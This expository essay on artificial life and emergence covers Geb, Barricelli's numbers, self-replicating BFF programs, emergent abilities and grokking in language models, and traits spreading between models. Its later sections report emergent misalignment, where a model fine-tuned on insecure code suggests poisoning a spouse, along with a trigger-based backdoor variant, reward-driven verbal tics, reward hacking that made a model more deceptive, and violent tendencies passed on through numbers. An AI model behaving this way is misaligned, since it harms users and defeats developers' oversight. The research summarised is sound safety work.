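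In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb had passed the test, and described it as the first artificial system to do so. He later found weaknesses in the statistics, revised them, and reported that Geb still passed. Unlike in the earlier worlds, new genes in Geb kept becoming established at a rate that chance could not explain.

Other researchers questioned whether the test measures what people care about. In 2005 Andrew Stout and Lee Spector applied the statistics to a simple system that few people would consider lifelike, and it also reached the highest class. The counters record whether new components last, but not whether they do anything interesting. A long series of slightly different ways to turn in a circle could score as well as the evolution of eyes and wings. Passing the test therefore seems to be much weaker evidence than its comparison with the fossil record suggests.

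Such measurements also cannot establish that a system is "unbounded", because that term describes what would happen if the system ran forever, and every run is finite. A total that is still rising after a million steps might level off after two million. Geb's grid can hold at most 400 organisms at once, which makes it hard to believe that diversity could grow there indefinitely.

The same caution applies to recent systems that use language models to make the changes. The full title of the 2025 paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine includes the phrase "open-ended evolution", but a run of 80 steps is too short to distinguish sustained invention from the early progress that Tierra and Avida also made. The score also can't rise above 100%, so an agent that solved every programming task couldn't be rewarded for improving further.

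## Self-replicating programs that arose from random code

Natural selection can't explain where the first replicator came from, because it needs something that already makes copies. Ray avoided this problem in Tierra by writing the first self-copying program by hand. In 2024 researchers at Google reported that such programs can also arise from random code. Two years later, some of the same researchers found that chance explains more of this result than they had thought.

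### Barricelli's numbers

The idea of growing digital organisms from a random start is about as old as electronic computers. Freeman Dyson recalls in *Nils A. Barricelli* that John von Neumann invited the biologist Nils Aall Barricelli to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953. Barricelli ran his experiments there on a machine with four kilobytes of memory. The resulting paper came out in Italian in 1954, and Tim Taylor (2026), in *News archive*, calls it the first published work on computational experiments in artificial life.

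Barricelli's *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* describes a row of squares, each empty or holding a whole number. In the next row, a 5 moves five squares to the right and a −3 moves three squares to the left. If the 5 lands directly below a −3, a second 5 appears three squares to the left of where the first one started. A number therefore multiplies only if it has suitable neighbours. When two different numbers land in the same square, another rule either leaves the square empty or fills it with a new number, which acts as a mutation.

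Barricelli filled one starting row by tossing coins. Soon, numbers formed groups that reproduced as a unit. One kind was a parasite, which reproduced only beside another kind and gradually destroyed it. In other experiments, damaged groups repaired one another. His longest runs lasted more than 5,000 generations, and a group from generation 5,000 quickly displaced a similar one from generation 1,800 when he put them in the same world.

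Evolution usually stopped within a few hundred generations because a single variety had filled the world. To keep it going, he used different mutation rules in different regions and swapped segments between worlds. He warned that his organisms "are not living". He had written the rule that copied each number, so only the self-reproducing groups of numbers arose by themselves.

### A soup of random programs

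Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with programs that had no built-in way to reproduce. Their "primordial soup" usually contained 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. A byte can take 256 values, and ten of these are instructions in a tiny language called BFF. The instructions work on the program's own text, using two movable pointers called heads:

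- Four instructions move the heads left or right.
- Two add one to a byte or subtract one from it.
- Two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's.
- Two brackets mark the start and end of a loop, which repeats until the first head is on a zero.

The other values do nothing when the computer reaches them. A random program contains only 64 × 10/256 = 2.5 instructions on average, so most programs do very little at first.

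In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and does the following with each pair:

1. It joins the two programs into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the first byte, for at most 8,192 steps.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

The code can overwrite any part of the joined string, so either program can change. Nothing scores the programs, and the computer never adds or removes one. In the standard version, random mutations also change bytes at a rate of 0.024%.

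A replicator in this soup can be a short loop that copies a byte, moves both heads and starts again. If it comes first in a pair, it overwrites its partner, and two copies go back to the soup. If it comes second, the other program may destroy it before it runs. One replicator that arose copied itself backwards, but the copies still worked because its code read the same in both directions.

### Detecting a takeover by compression

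A replicator may be only a fragment of a program, which makes it hard to find directly. The researchers instead looked for the effect of many copies, using a measure they call high-order entropy. It equals *H* − *C*, where *H* is the information per byte expected from the frequencies of the byte values alone, and *C* is the number of bits per byte after compression.

In a random soup, *H* and *C* are both about 8 bits, so the measure is close to zero. If the soup is one program repeated, and the program's 64 bytes are all different, *H* is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. *C* is almost zero because the compressor stores the program only once, so the measure is nearly 6. A soup of only zeros also compresses very well, but its *H* is zero too, so it doesn't register as a takeover.

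The measure jumped in 40% of 1,000 standard runs within 16,000 epochs. Other versions of the experiment tested possible causes:

| Version | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Standard, 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| No mutation, 16,000 epochs | about the same |
| No mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, 16,000 epochs | about 50% |
| Standard, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| One hand-written replicator added, 128 epochs | 22% |

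Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. The experiments show that replicators can take over without mutation, and that few soups of random programs contain a successful replicator at the start.

These results don't show that interaction finds replicators better than chance does. The random starting soup contains only 131,072 programs, whereas a full run returns programs to the soup about 2.1 billion times (16,000 × 131,072). A fair comparison has to test as many random programs as a full run returns to the soup.

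### How well chance does by itself

Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, made that comparison in *BFF* (2026). By then the team had a test for individual replicators. The test runs a program with random bytes as its partner, takes the supposed copy, gives it a new random partner, and continues for five generations. It repeats this several times and checks how many bytes come out the same. A program counts as a replicator if it scores at least 48 out of 64.

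| Where the programs came from | Average number tested to find a replicator |
|---|---|
| The soup, with interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

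The value 64 helps because the two heads can then more easily start exactly one program length apart, at matching places in the two programs. With this last mixture, chance needed about 1/53 as many programs as the soup did. The paper gives a factor of 25, apparently because it counts interactions, each of which changes two programs.

The soup was thus about six times as efficient as uniform sampling. This may be partly because interaction changes which bytes are common, since sampling bytes in the proportions found in the soup worked 17 times as well as uniform sampling. But someone who knows which bytes are instructions can choose a much better mixture and find replicators without any interaction.

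Sampling replaces all 64 bytes at once, while an interaction in the soup typically changes only 1% or 2% of them, so Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation, with a 1% chance of changing each byte between tests. This needed 440 million programs to find a self-replicator with uniform bytes and 19 million with the soup's own proportions, so the soup did better than both. The best mixture still needed only about a million, but it contains human knowledge of the language, which the soup did not have. The soup seems to search reasonably well, but Knierim and colleagues conclude that it is not unusually powerful.

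These figures also help explain the 2024 results. At one replicator per 29 million random programs, only about one starting soup in 220 would contain any, but 2.1 billion independent random programs would contain about 72. This is a rough estimate, because Knierim and colleagues mainly used a version of BFF whose single copy instruction moves one of the heads automatically.

### Why finding a replicator is different from spreading it

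The 2026 paper also tested whether replicators have to be built up from smaller copied pieces, somewhat as Barricelli's numbers joined into groups. It defines a merger as the copying of a run of bytes that had not been copied together before. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, so they form a tree. In some experiments the researchers limited the depth of this tree, and in others they limited how many different pieces a string could come from. The computer cancelled any interaction that broke the limit, leaving both programs unchanged.

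Replicators still appeared but did not take over. They appeared somewhat later under the tightest limits that allowed mergers. In the most extreme version, programs could not copy anything and could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Even then, within 50 million epochs, 40% of runs produced a program that could replicate under the normal rules.

The 2024 study could not have found this, because measuring compression detects only replicators that take over the soup. A soup where several replicators had appeared and died out would look much the same as one where none had ever appeared. Replicators apparently die out often, since even the hand-written one took over in only 22% of the short runs.

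Chance can therefore produce the first replicator, but replicators spread only by copying themselves. If a computer keeps generating random programs separately, a replicator occasionally turns up but has no effect on the others. In the soup, a replicator can overwrite the programs it is paired with, and its copies can do the same. If the number of copies doubled every epoch, one replicator would fill half the soup in 16 epochs.

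### What followed the first replicators

Once replicators are common, the soup meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and the variants that overwrite the most neighbours spread.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced one run in detail. The first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355 but could not tolerate zeros, which end loops. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators that tolerated them took over. In *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, Fischbacher (2025) compares this to a disease and the evolution of immunity.

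The researchers saw a similar succession when they used the instructions of the Z80, a real computer chip. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied this succession in 32-byte programs in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. The earliest replicators copied two bytes at a time, using a chain of instructions that filled the whole program. Later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes and survived mutations better. When the team removed that instruction and its close relatives, replicators evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop, but they took much longer to spread.

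Cicala and colleagues also had each program calculate the value of a formula, and a correct answer raised the program's chance of interacting from 30% to as much as 100%. The number of formulas solved fell as the first replicators spread, because they had no room for other code, and rose again as compact replicators spread. Rewarding correct answers also made the compact replicators take over sooner. The reward adds an element of selective breeding, but a program that solved its formula still had to copy itself.

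Barricelli had tried something similar. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two of his organisms competing for the same place played a simple game, and the winner reproduced. The organisms' strategies improved over the generations.

### Who supplied the ability to copy

The Google researchers chose a language that made replicators possible, though they did not write the replicators themselves. They based BFF on Brainfuck, an existing minimal language, but replaced its input and output instructions with instructions for copying bytes. They also let programs overwrite themselves and their partners. The researchers supplied the interpreter, which carries out the instructions, and nothing in the soup could alter it.

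Other languages gave very different results. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the other program, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. A modified version of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte replicator. No replicator arose in either version after billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest replicator strongly affects whether replicators arise, but is not the only factor.

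Earlier work with Avida also showed how much self-replication depends on the available instructions. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible eight-instruction Avida programs. Only 914, or about one in 228 million, could replicate, and no seven-instruction program could. All 914 used Avida's built-in instructions for reserving memory, copying and dividing.

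Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, had already found that changing the mixture of instructions can make replicators far more common among random programs. A billion random programs of 15 instructions contained 58 replicators. When the researchers chose instructions in the proportions found in those 58, another billion programs contained 14,495. They also pointed out that replicators would be very easy to find in a language where one instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence".

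Even a system that can run any program does not necessarily support more than trivial self-replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by constructing an example, a system of cells broadly like Conway's Game of Life.

Life-like order therefore arises by itself in some artificial worlds but not in others. In BFF, replication can appear without a goal or a hand-written ancestor, provided that someone has supplied an interpreter and a way to copy single bytes. This is still a real result, because a program that copies itself is far more complex than an instruction that copies one byte.

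The soup experiment is much weaker evidence about how life began on Earth. Fischbacher points out that a chemical version of the interpreter would have to be extremely complex, and that the experiment does not explain where the energy to run it would come from. Even finding the matching bracket of a loop would be nearly impossible for a simple chemical machine. He suggests that real chemistry may be rich enough to start evolution in some other way, and notes that life seems to have appeared on Earth soon after conditions allowed it.

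## Abilities that language models acquired without being taught them

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it introduced in 2020, only to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The model also learned to add, and to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Nobody wrote a procedure for addition into it, just as nobody wrote the replicators that arose in Google's soup of random code. Unlike the soup, GPT-3 was trained toward an objective, but that objective did not include arithmetic.

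Language models can learn arithmetic without being taught it, because it helps them predict text. When a text contains "48 + 76 =", the next number is usually 124, and a network that can work out the sum makes a smaller error than one that guesses. Training by gradient descent therefore favours changes that make the network better at sums. Memorising answers would also reduce the error, but there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and few of them are likely to appear in the training text.

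In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 by showing it some solved problems followed by a new one. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts), got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and a tenth of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, though they may have missed some because they searched for only two ways of writing a sum. The model also sometimes failed to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers. However, the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models did better on numbers that occur often in text.

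Newer models have surpassed these scores. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed two months later. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how newer reasoning models also go through large amounts of reinforcement learning, so such skill is no longer an untaught by-product of predicting words. GPT-3's clumsy addition is in some ways a better example of an ability nobody set out to teach.

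### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3's parameters do not change while it reads a prompt, but examples in the prompt can still improve its answers. Researchers call this in-context learning. In one test by Brown and colleagues, the model had to recover a word such as "succession" from a version with a random symbol or space between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are unlikely to be common in ordinary text, so the model probably learned something from the prompt. The researchers left open how often a model learns a new task from the prompt and how often it recognises one from training.

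Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found a mechanism that explains at least part of this ability. Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Two heads in different layers can work together as follows:

1. The first head adds to each word's position a record of the word before it.
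2. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier position whose record matches the current word.
3. its output makes the word at that position more likely to come next.

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The earlier "sat" carries a record that "cat" came before it, so the model predicts "sat" as a more likely next word. The same procedure works on a repeated string of random words, so it does not rely on the model having memorised the phrase.

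Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, in models of every size that had more than one layer. Most of the models' ability to use earlier text appeared in the same period. When Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability changed too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the ability. The evidence that the heads produce it in large models is mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues suspect that most of the ability in large models comes from looser versions of the mechanism, which match similar words as well as identical ones.

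### Jumps with size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion.

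The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, also did no better than guessing on a test called Word in Context. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google later built PaLM, a model of similar design with 540 billion parameters, and it did much better than guessing. Experts who looked at GPT-3's failure had not known that greater size would be enough.

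Some of the curves have very few points, though. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last model is more than thirteen times the size of the one before, so the graph would look the same whether scores rose steadily or suddenly between them.

### How scoring can create a jump

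Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A test of addition usually gives a point only if every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer of *L* digits is right with probability *p*^*L*. For five digits this gives:

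| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 95% |

If a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it gets two more digits right on average, but its score for whole answers rises from 3% to 59%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 0.2 per digit, only about one answer in 3,000 is completely right, so the model will probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

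The prediction held up well, although Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits are not really independent. When they rescored the answers of GPT-3 models by how many digits were wrong, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smaller models scored above zero. They also looked at the jumps that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of those jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scores, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice questions. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-classifying networks by giving credit only when a network got several images in a row right.

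This explanation is convincing for many published curves, but it is incomplete. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Jason Wei said that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. A calculator that gets 3% of sums right is useless and one that gets 95% right is nearly useful, even if the improvement was gradual. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the explanation cannot be used to predict which scores will jump or when. Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem in 2022, and pointed out that some jumps occur on tasks where the answer is a single choice rather than a string of digits.

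For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth curve of Brier scores can therefore hide the point at which a model becomes able to answer the questions.

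Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes one in a retrieval task, which a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers.

### The same training with different random numbers

Most of these curves show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial connection strengths and the order of the data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

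As the networks got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If the share rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next, for example, the odds change only moderately, but the most likely result of a single run switches from failure to success. A laboratory that trains one model of each size would probably see a jump, and with another random seed it might see the jump at a different size. There was also a real threshold, since no single-layer network succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

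The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking had not created them. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after scrambling its last layers and retraining 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the smaller version scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Every copy of a version three times as large reached roughly that level. The copies that scored near zero had not learned to reply in the required format, so the jump had more to do with answer format than with knowledge of the answers.

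Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when an ability appears during training. They used snapshots of Pythia, a family of small language models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all models in the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point for each seed, and on average earlier in larger models.

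The sudden improvement appeared when certain attention heads acquired useful patterns, including a pair much like the induction mechanism. The researchers then took the snapshot of the model from just before the jump and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the patterns from just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the patterns caused it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this finding. In a simplified network, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

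Whether these abilities appear suddenly is still contested, according to a textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Both sides seem partly right. Scoring methods exaggerate many of the jumps in ability between model sizes, but a single network can acquire an ability quite abruptly during training, at a time that depends partly on chance.

### Is "emergence" the right word?

Krakauer and colleagues object that language model researchers use "emergence" for any sudden rise in a score, or for any ability that nobody trained for. In the study of complex systems, the term refers to a reorganisation that makes a shorter description possible. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without following each molecule. The change need not be sudden or surprising. A sudden gain is also not enough to show emergence, since a program that works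 only once its last line is in place will show one too.

They also point out that a language model takes in an enormous amount of structured knowledge, whereas the molecules of a fluid follow a few simple rules. The text that trained GPT-3 presumably included worked sums and explanations of how to add, so "untaught" is a slight exaggeration, although nobody chose addition as a lesson or wrote the method into the network.

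Krakauer and colleagues' demand for a shorter description seems reasonable, and it is close to Berenstain's requirement that emergent behaviour be compressible. Bedau's weak emergence has no such condition. Finding a shorter description requires looking inside the network, so test scores cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues considered the evidence for language models incomplete, but researchers have found such a description for one much smaller network.

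### A network that adds by trigonometry

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". By examining the connection strengths, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had arrived at:

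1. It turns each input into an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two inputs with the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and the matching one for sines. This gives the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The cosine is exactly 1 when *c* is correct.
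4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

A single frequency would not reliably separate the right answer from wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's cosines add up to about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

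Experiments on the network strongly support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output clearly increased its error, while keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, its accuracy did not change.

The network memorised the sums during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric method, while its error on unseen sums hardly changed. Its accuracy on those sums jumped only when it then shed the memorised answers. The main cause was probably a rule in the training program that steadily shrinks all the connection strengths, because the trigonometric method works with smaller strengths than a memorised table does. Without this rule or a similar constraint, the network only memorised the sums.

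Nanda and colleagues could measure the hidden progress only because they already knew the final method, and they could not predict when a jump would come. Their result also does not show how chatbots add. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), even small networks trained on modular addition learn one of two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza". *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found no single general procedure for ordinary addition in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, and Claude's two-path method for adding 36 and 59 differs from all of these.

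### A sudden gain without reproduction

In both the addition network and Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria, a new ability became visible suddenly, after a long preparation that ordinary measurements had missed. The later usefulness of the bacteria's early mutations for consuming citrate cannot explain why those mutations spread. But training apparently strengthened the trigonometric method while it was still incomplete, because the method allowed smaller connection strengths.

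The bigger difference is that nothing in the network reproduced. Gradient descent altered one network repeatedly, as it did with the hide-and-seek players. Repeating the training with different seeds produces a varied collection of networks, rather like Lenski's twelve flasks, but no run inherits anything from the successful ones.

People did set the standard of success, which was correct sums and small connection strengths. Trigonometry was a good way to achieve both, although nobody had asked for it. Thompson's circuit also met his standard in a way he had not planned, but this took a population of circuits and 5,000 generations of breeding.

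## Goblins and other habits that spread from one model to the next

Commercial language models, unlike networks that researchers train separately from scratch, can inherit habits from one another because companies train new models partly on text that older models have written. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which models had produced over 98% of the data used to shape a new model's behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI described how a habit involving goblins had spread from one model to the next in this way.

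### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

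A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before the user's own text) told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

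The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained the model for this personality by reinforcement learning, with a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style. Investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, answers containing the words received a higher reward. OpenAI does not explain why, but a goblin metaphor is presumably an easy way to sound playful. The reward encouraged something its designers had not considered, as did Sims's score for walking, which also rewarded falling over.

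Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without it. The same connection strengths produce all of a model's responses, so a change that makes a word more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. OpenAI tracked responses with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. That fits the figures from ChatGPT, because if both rates double, mentions become more common overall but remain just as concentrated in Nerdy responses.

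OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.
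5. The fine-tuned model produces the word even more readily.

The fourth step can carry a habit into a new model. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unusually often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It was released without the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's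 *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* adds that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

The evidence about the reward is fairly strong, because it comes from comparing answers to the same tasks. The role of the fine-tuning data is less certain. The data contained mentions of goblins, so GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from it, but OpenAI does not report training one model with those examples and another without them. GPT-5.5's training also began before the fix, so the old reward may have affected the model directly.

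### Insecure code and malicious answers

The goblins spread from one prompt to others. In early 2025, Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues had found a more worrying kind of spread, which they later reported in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

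Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers discovered this. They asked the model to rate the security of its code out of 100, and it answered 15. It rated its own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values, at 40. This made the researchers curious, so they tested it. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when they said they were fed up with their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

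The model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They also varied the training data to find the cause, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports:

| Fine-tuning data | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
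| 6,000 examples of insecure code | Yes |
| Only 500 examples of insecure code | Few |
| The same requests with secure code | None |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for teaching | None |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |

The version with a teacher is the most informative because only the request changed, while the model's responses in the training data stayed the same. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. It also seems to matter that the code would harm a user who had not asked for insecure code.

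Before publishing, the researchers also asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the raters judged the real results highly surprising. The collectors of evolutionary anecdotes did not measure surprise this way.

### A villain already in the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offered an explanation. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and found that good advice on the same subjects did not produce it. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

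Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the network, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a network's internal activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognise. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 that had become most active, and artificially strengthened each one in the original model. Ten had a strong effect on how malicious the model's answers were. The most influential feature normally became active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer.

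This suggests that GPT-4o had learned how villains talk from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthened this existing pattern. Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria likewise already had the transporter gene they needed. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four other models and traced them to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

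Two other results support the explanation. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the only feedback on an answer is a single number. That is very little information to build a malicious character from, but it may be enough to strengthen an existing one. The effect is also easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code brought the rate of malicious answers back to zero.

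The size of the effect depends heavily on the data and the questions. Quanta Magazine cites a study in which bad medical or financial advice led to malicious answers 40% of the time, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% to 34.5% for three models. Most of these experiments used bad answers that another language model had generated for them. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Training that led a model to game real coding tasks made it more deceptive, but not broadly malicious.

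Emergent misalignment shows that developers can put more into a model's training data than they realise, which matters if that model later writes another model's training data. It is not itself evolution, because it involves one model and one round of training.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

Betley and colleagues also got malicious answers by fine-tuning a model on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. In work first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that numbers without such associations can also pass a trait from one model to another, which they call subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it continue random sequences of numbers. They removed any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student picked owls as its favourite animal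 more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before (Hughes 2026, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*). Violent tendencies passed between models in the same way.

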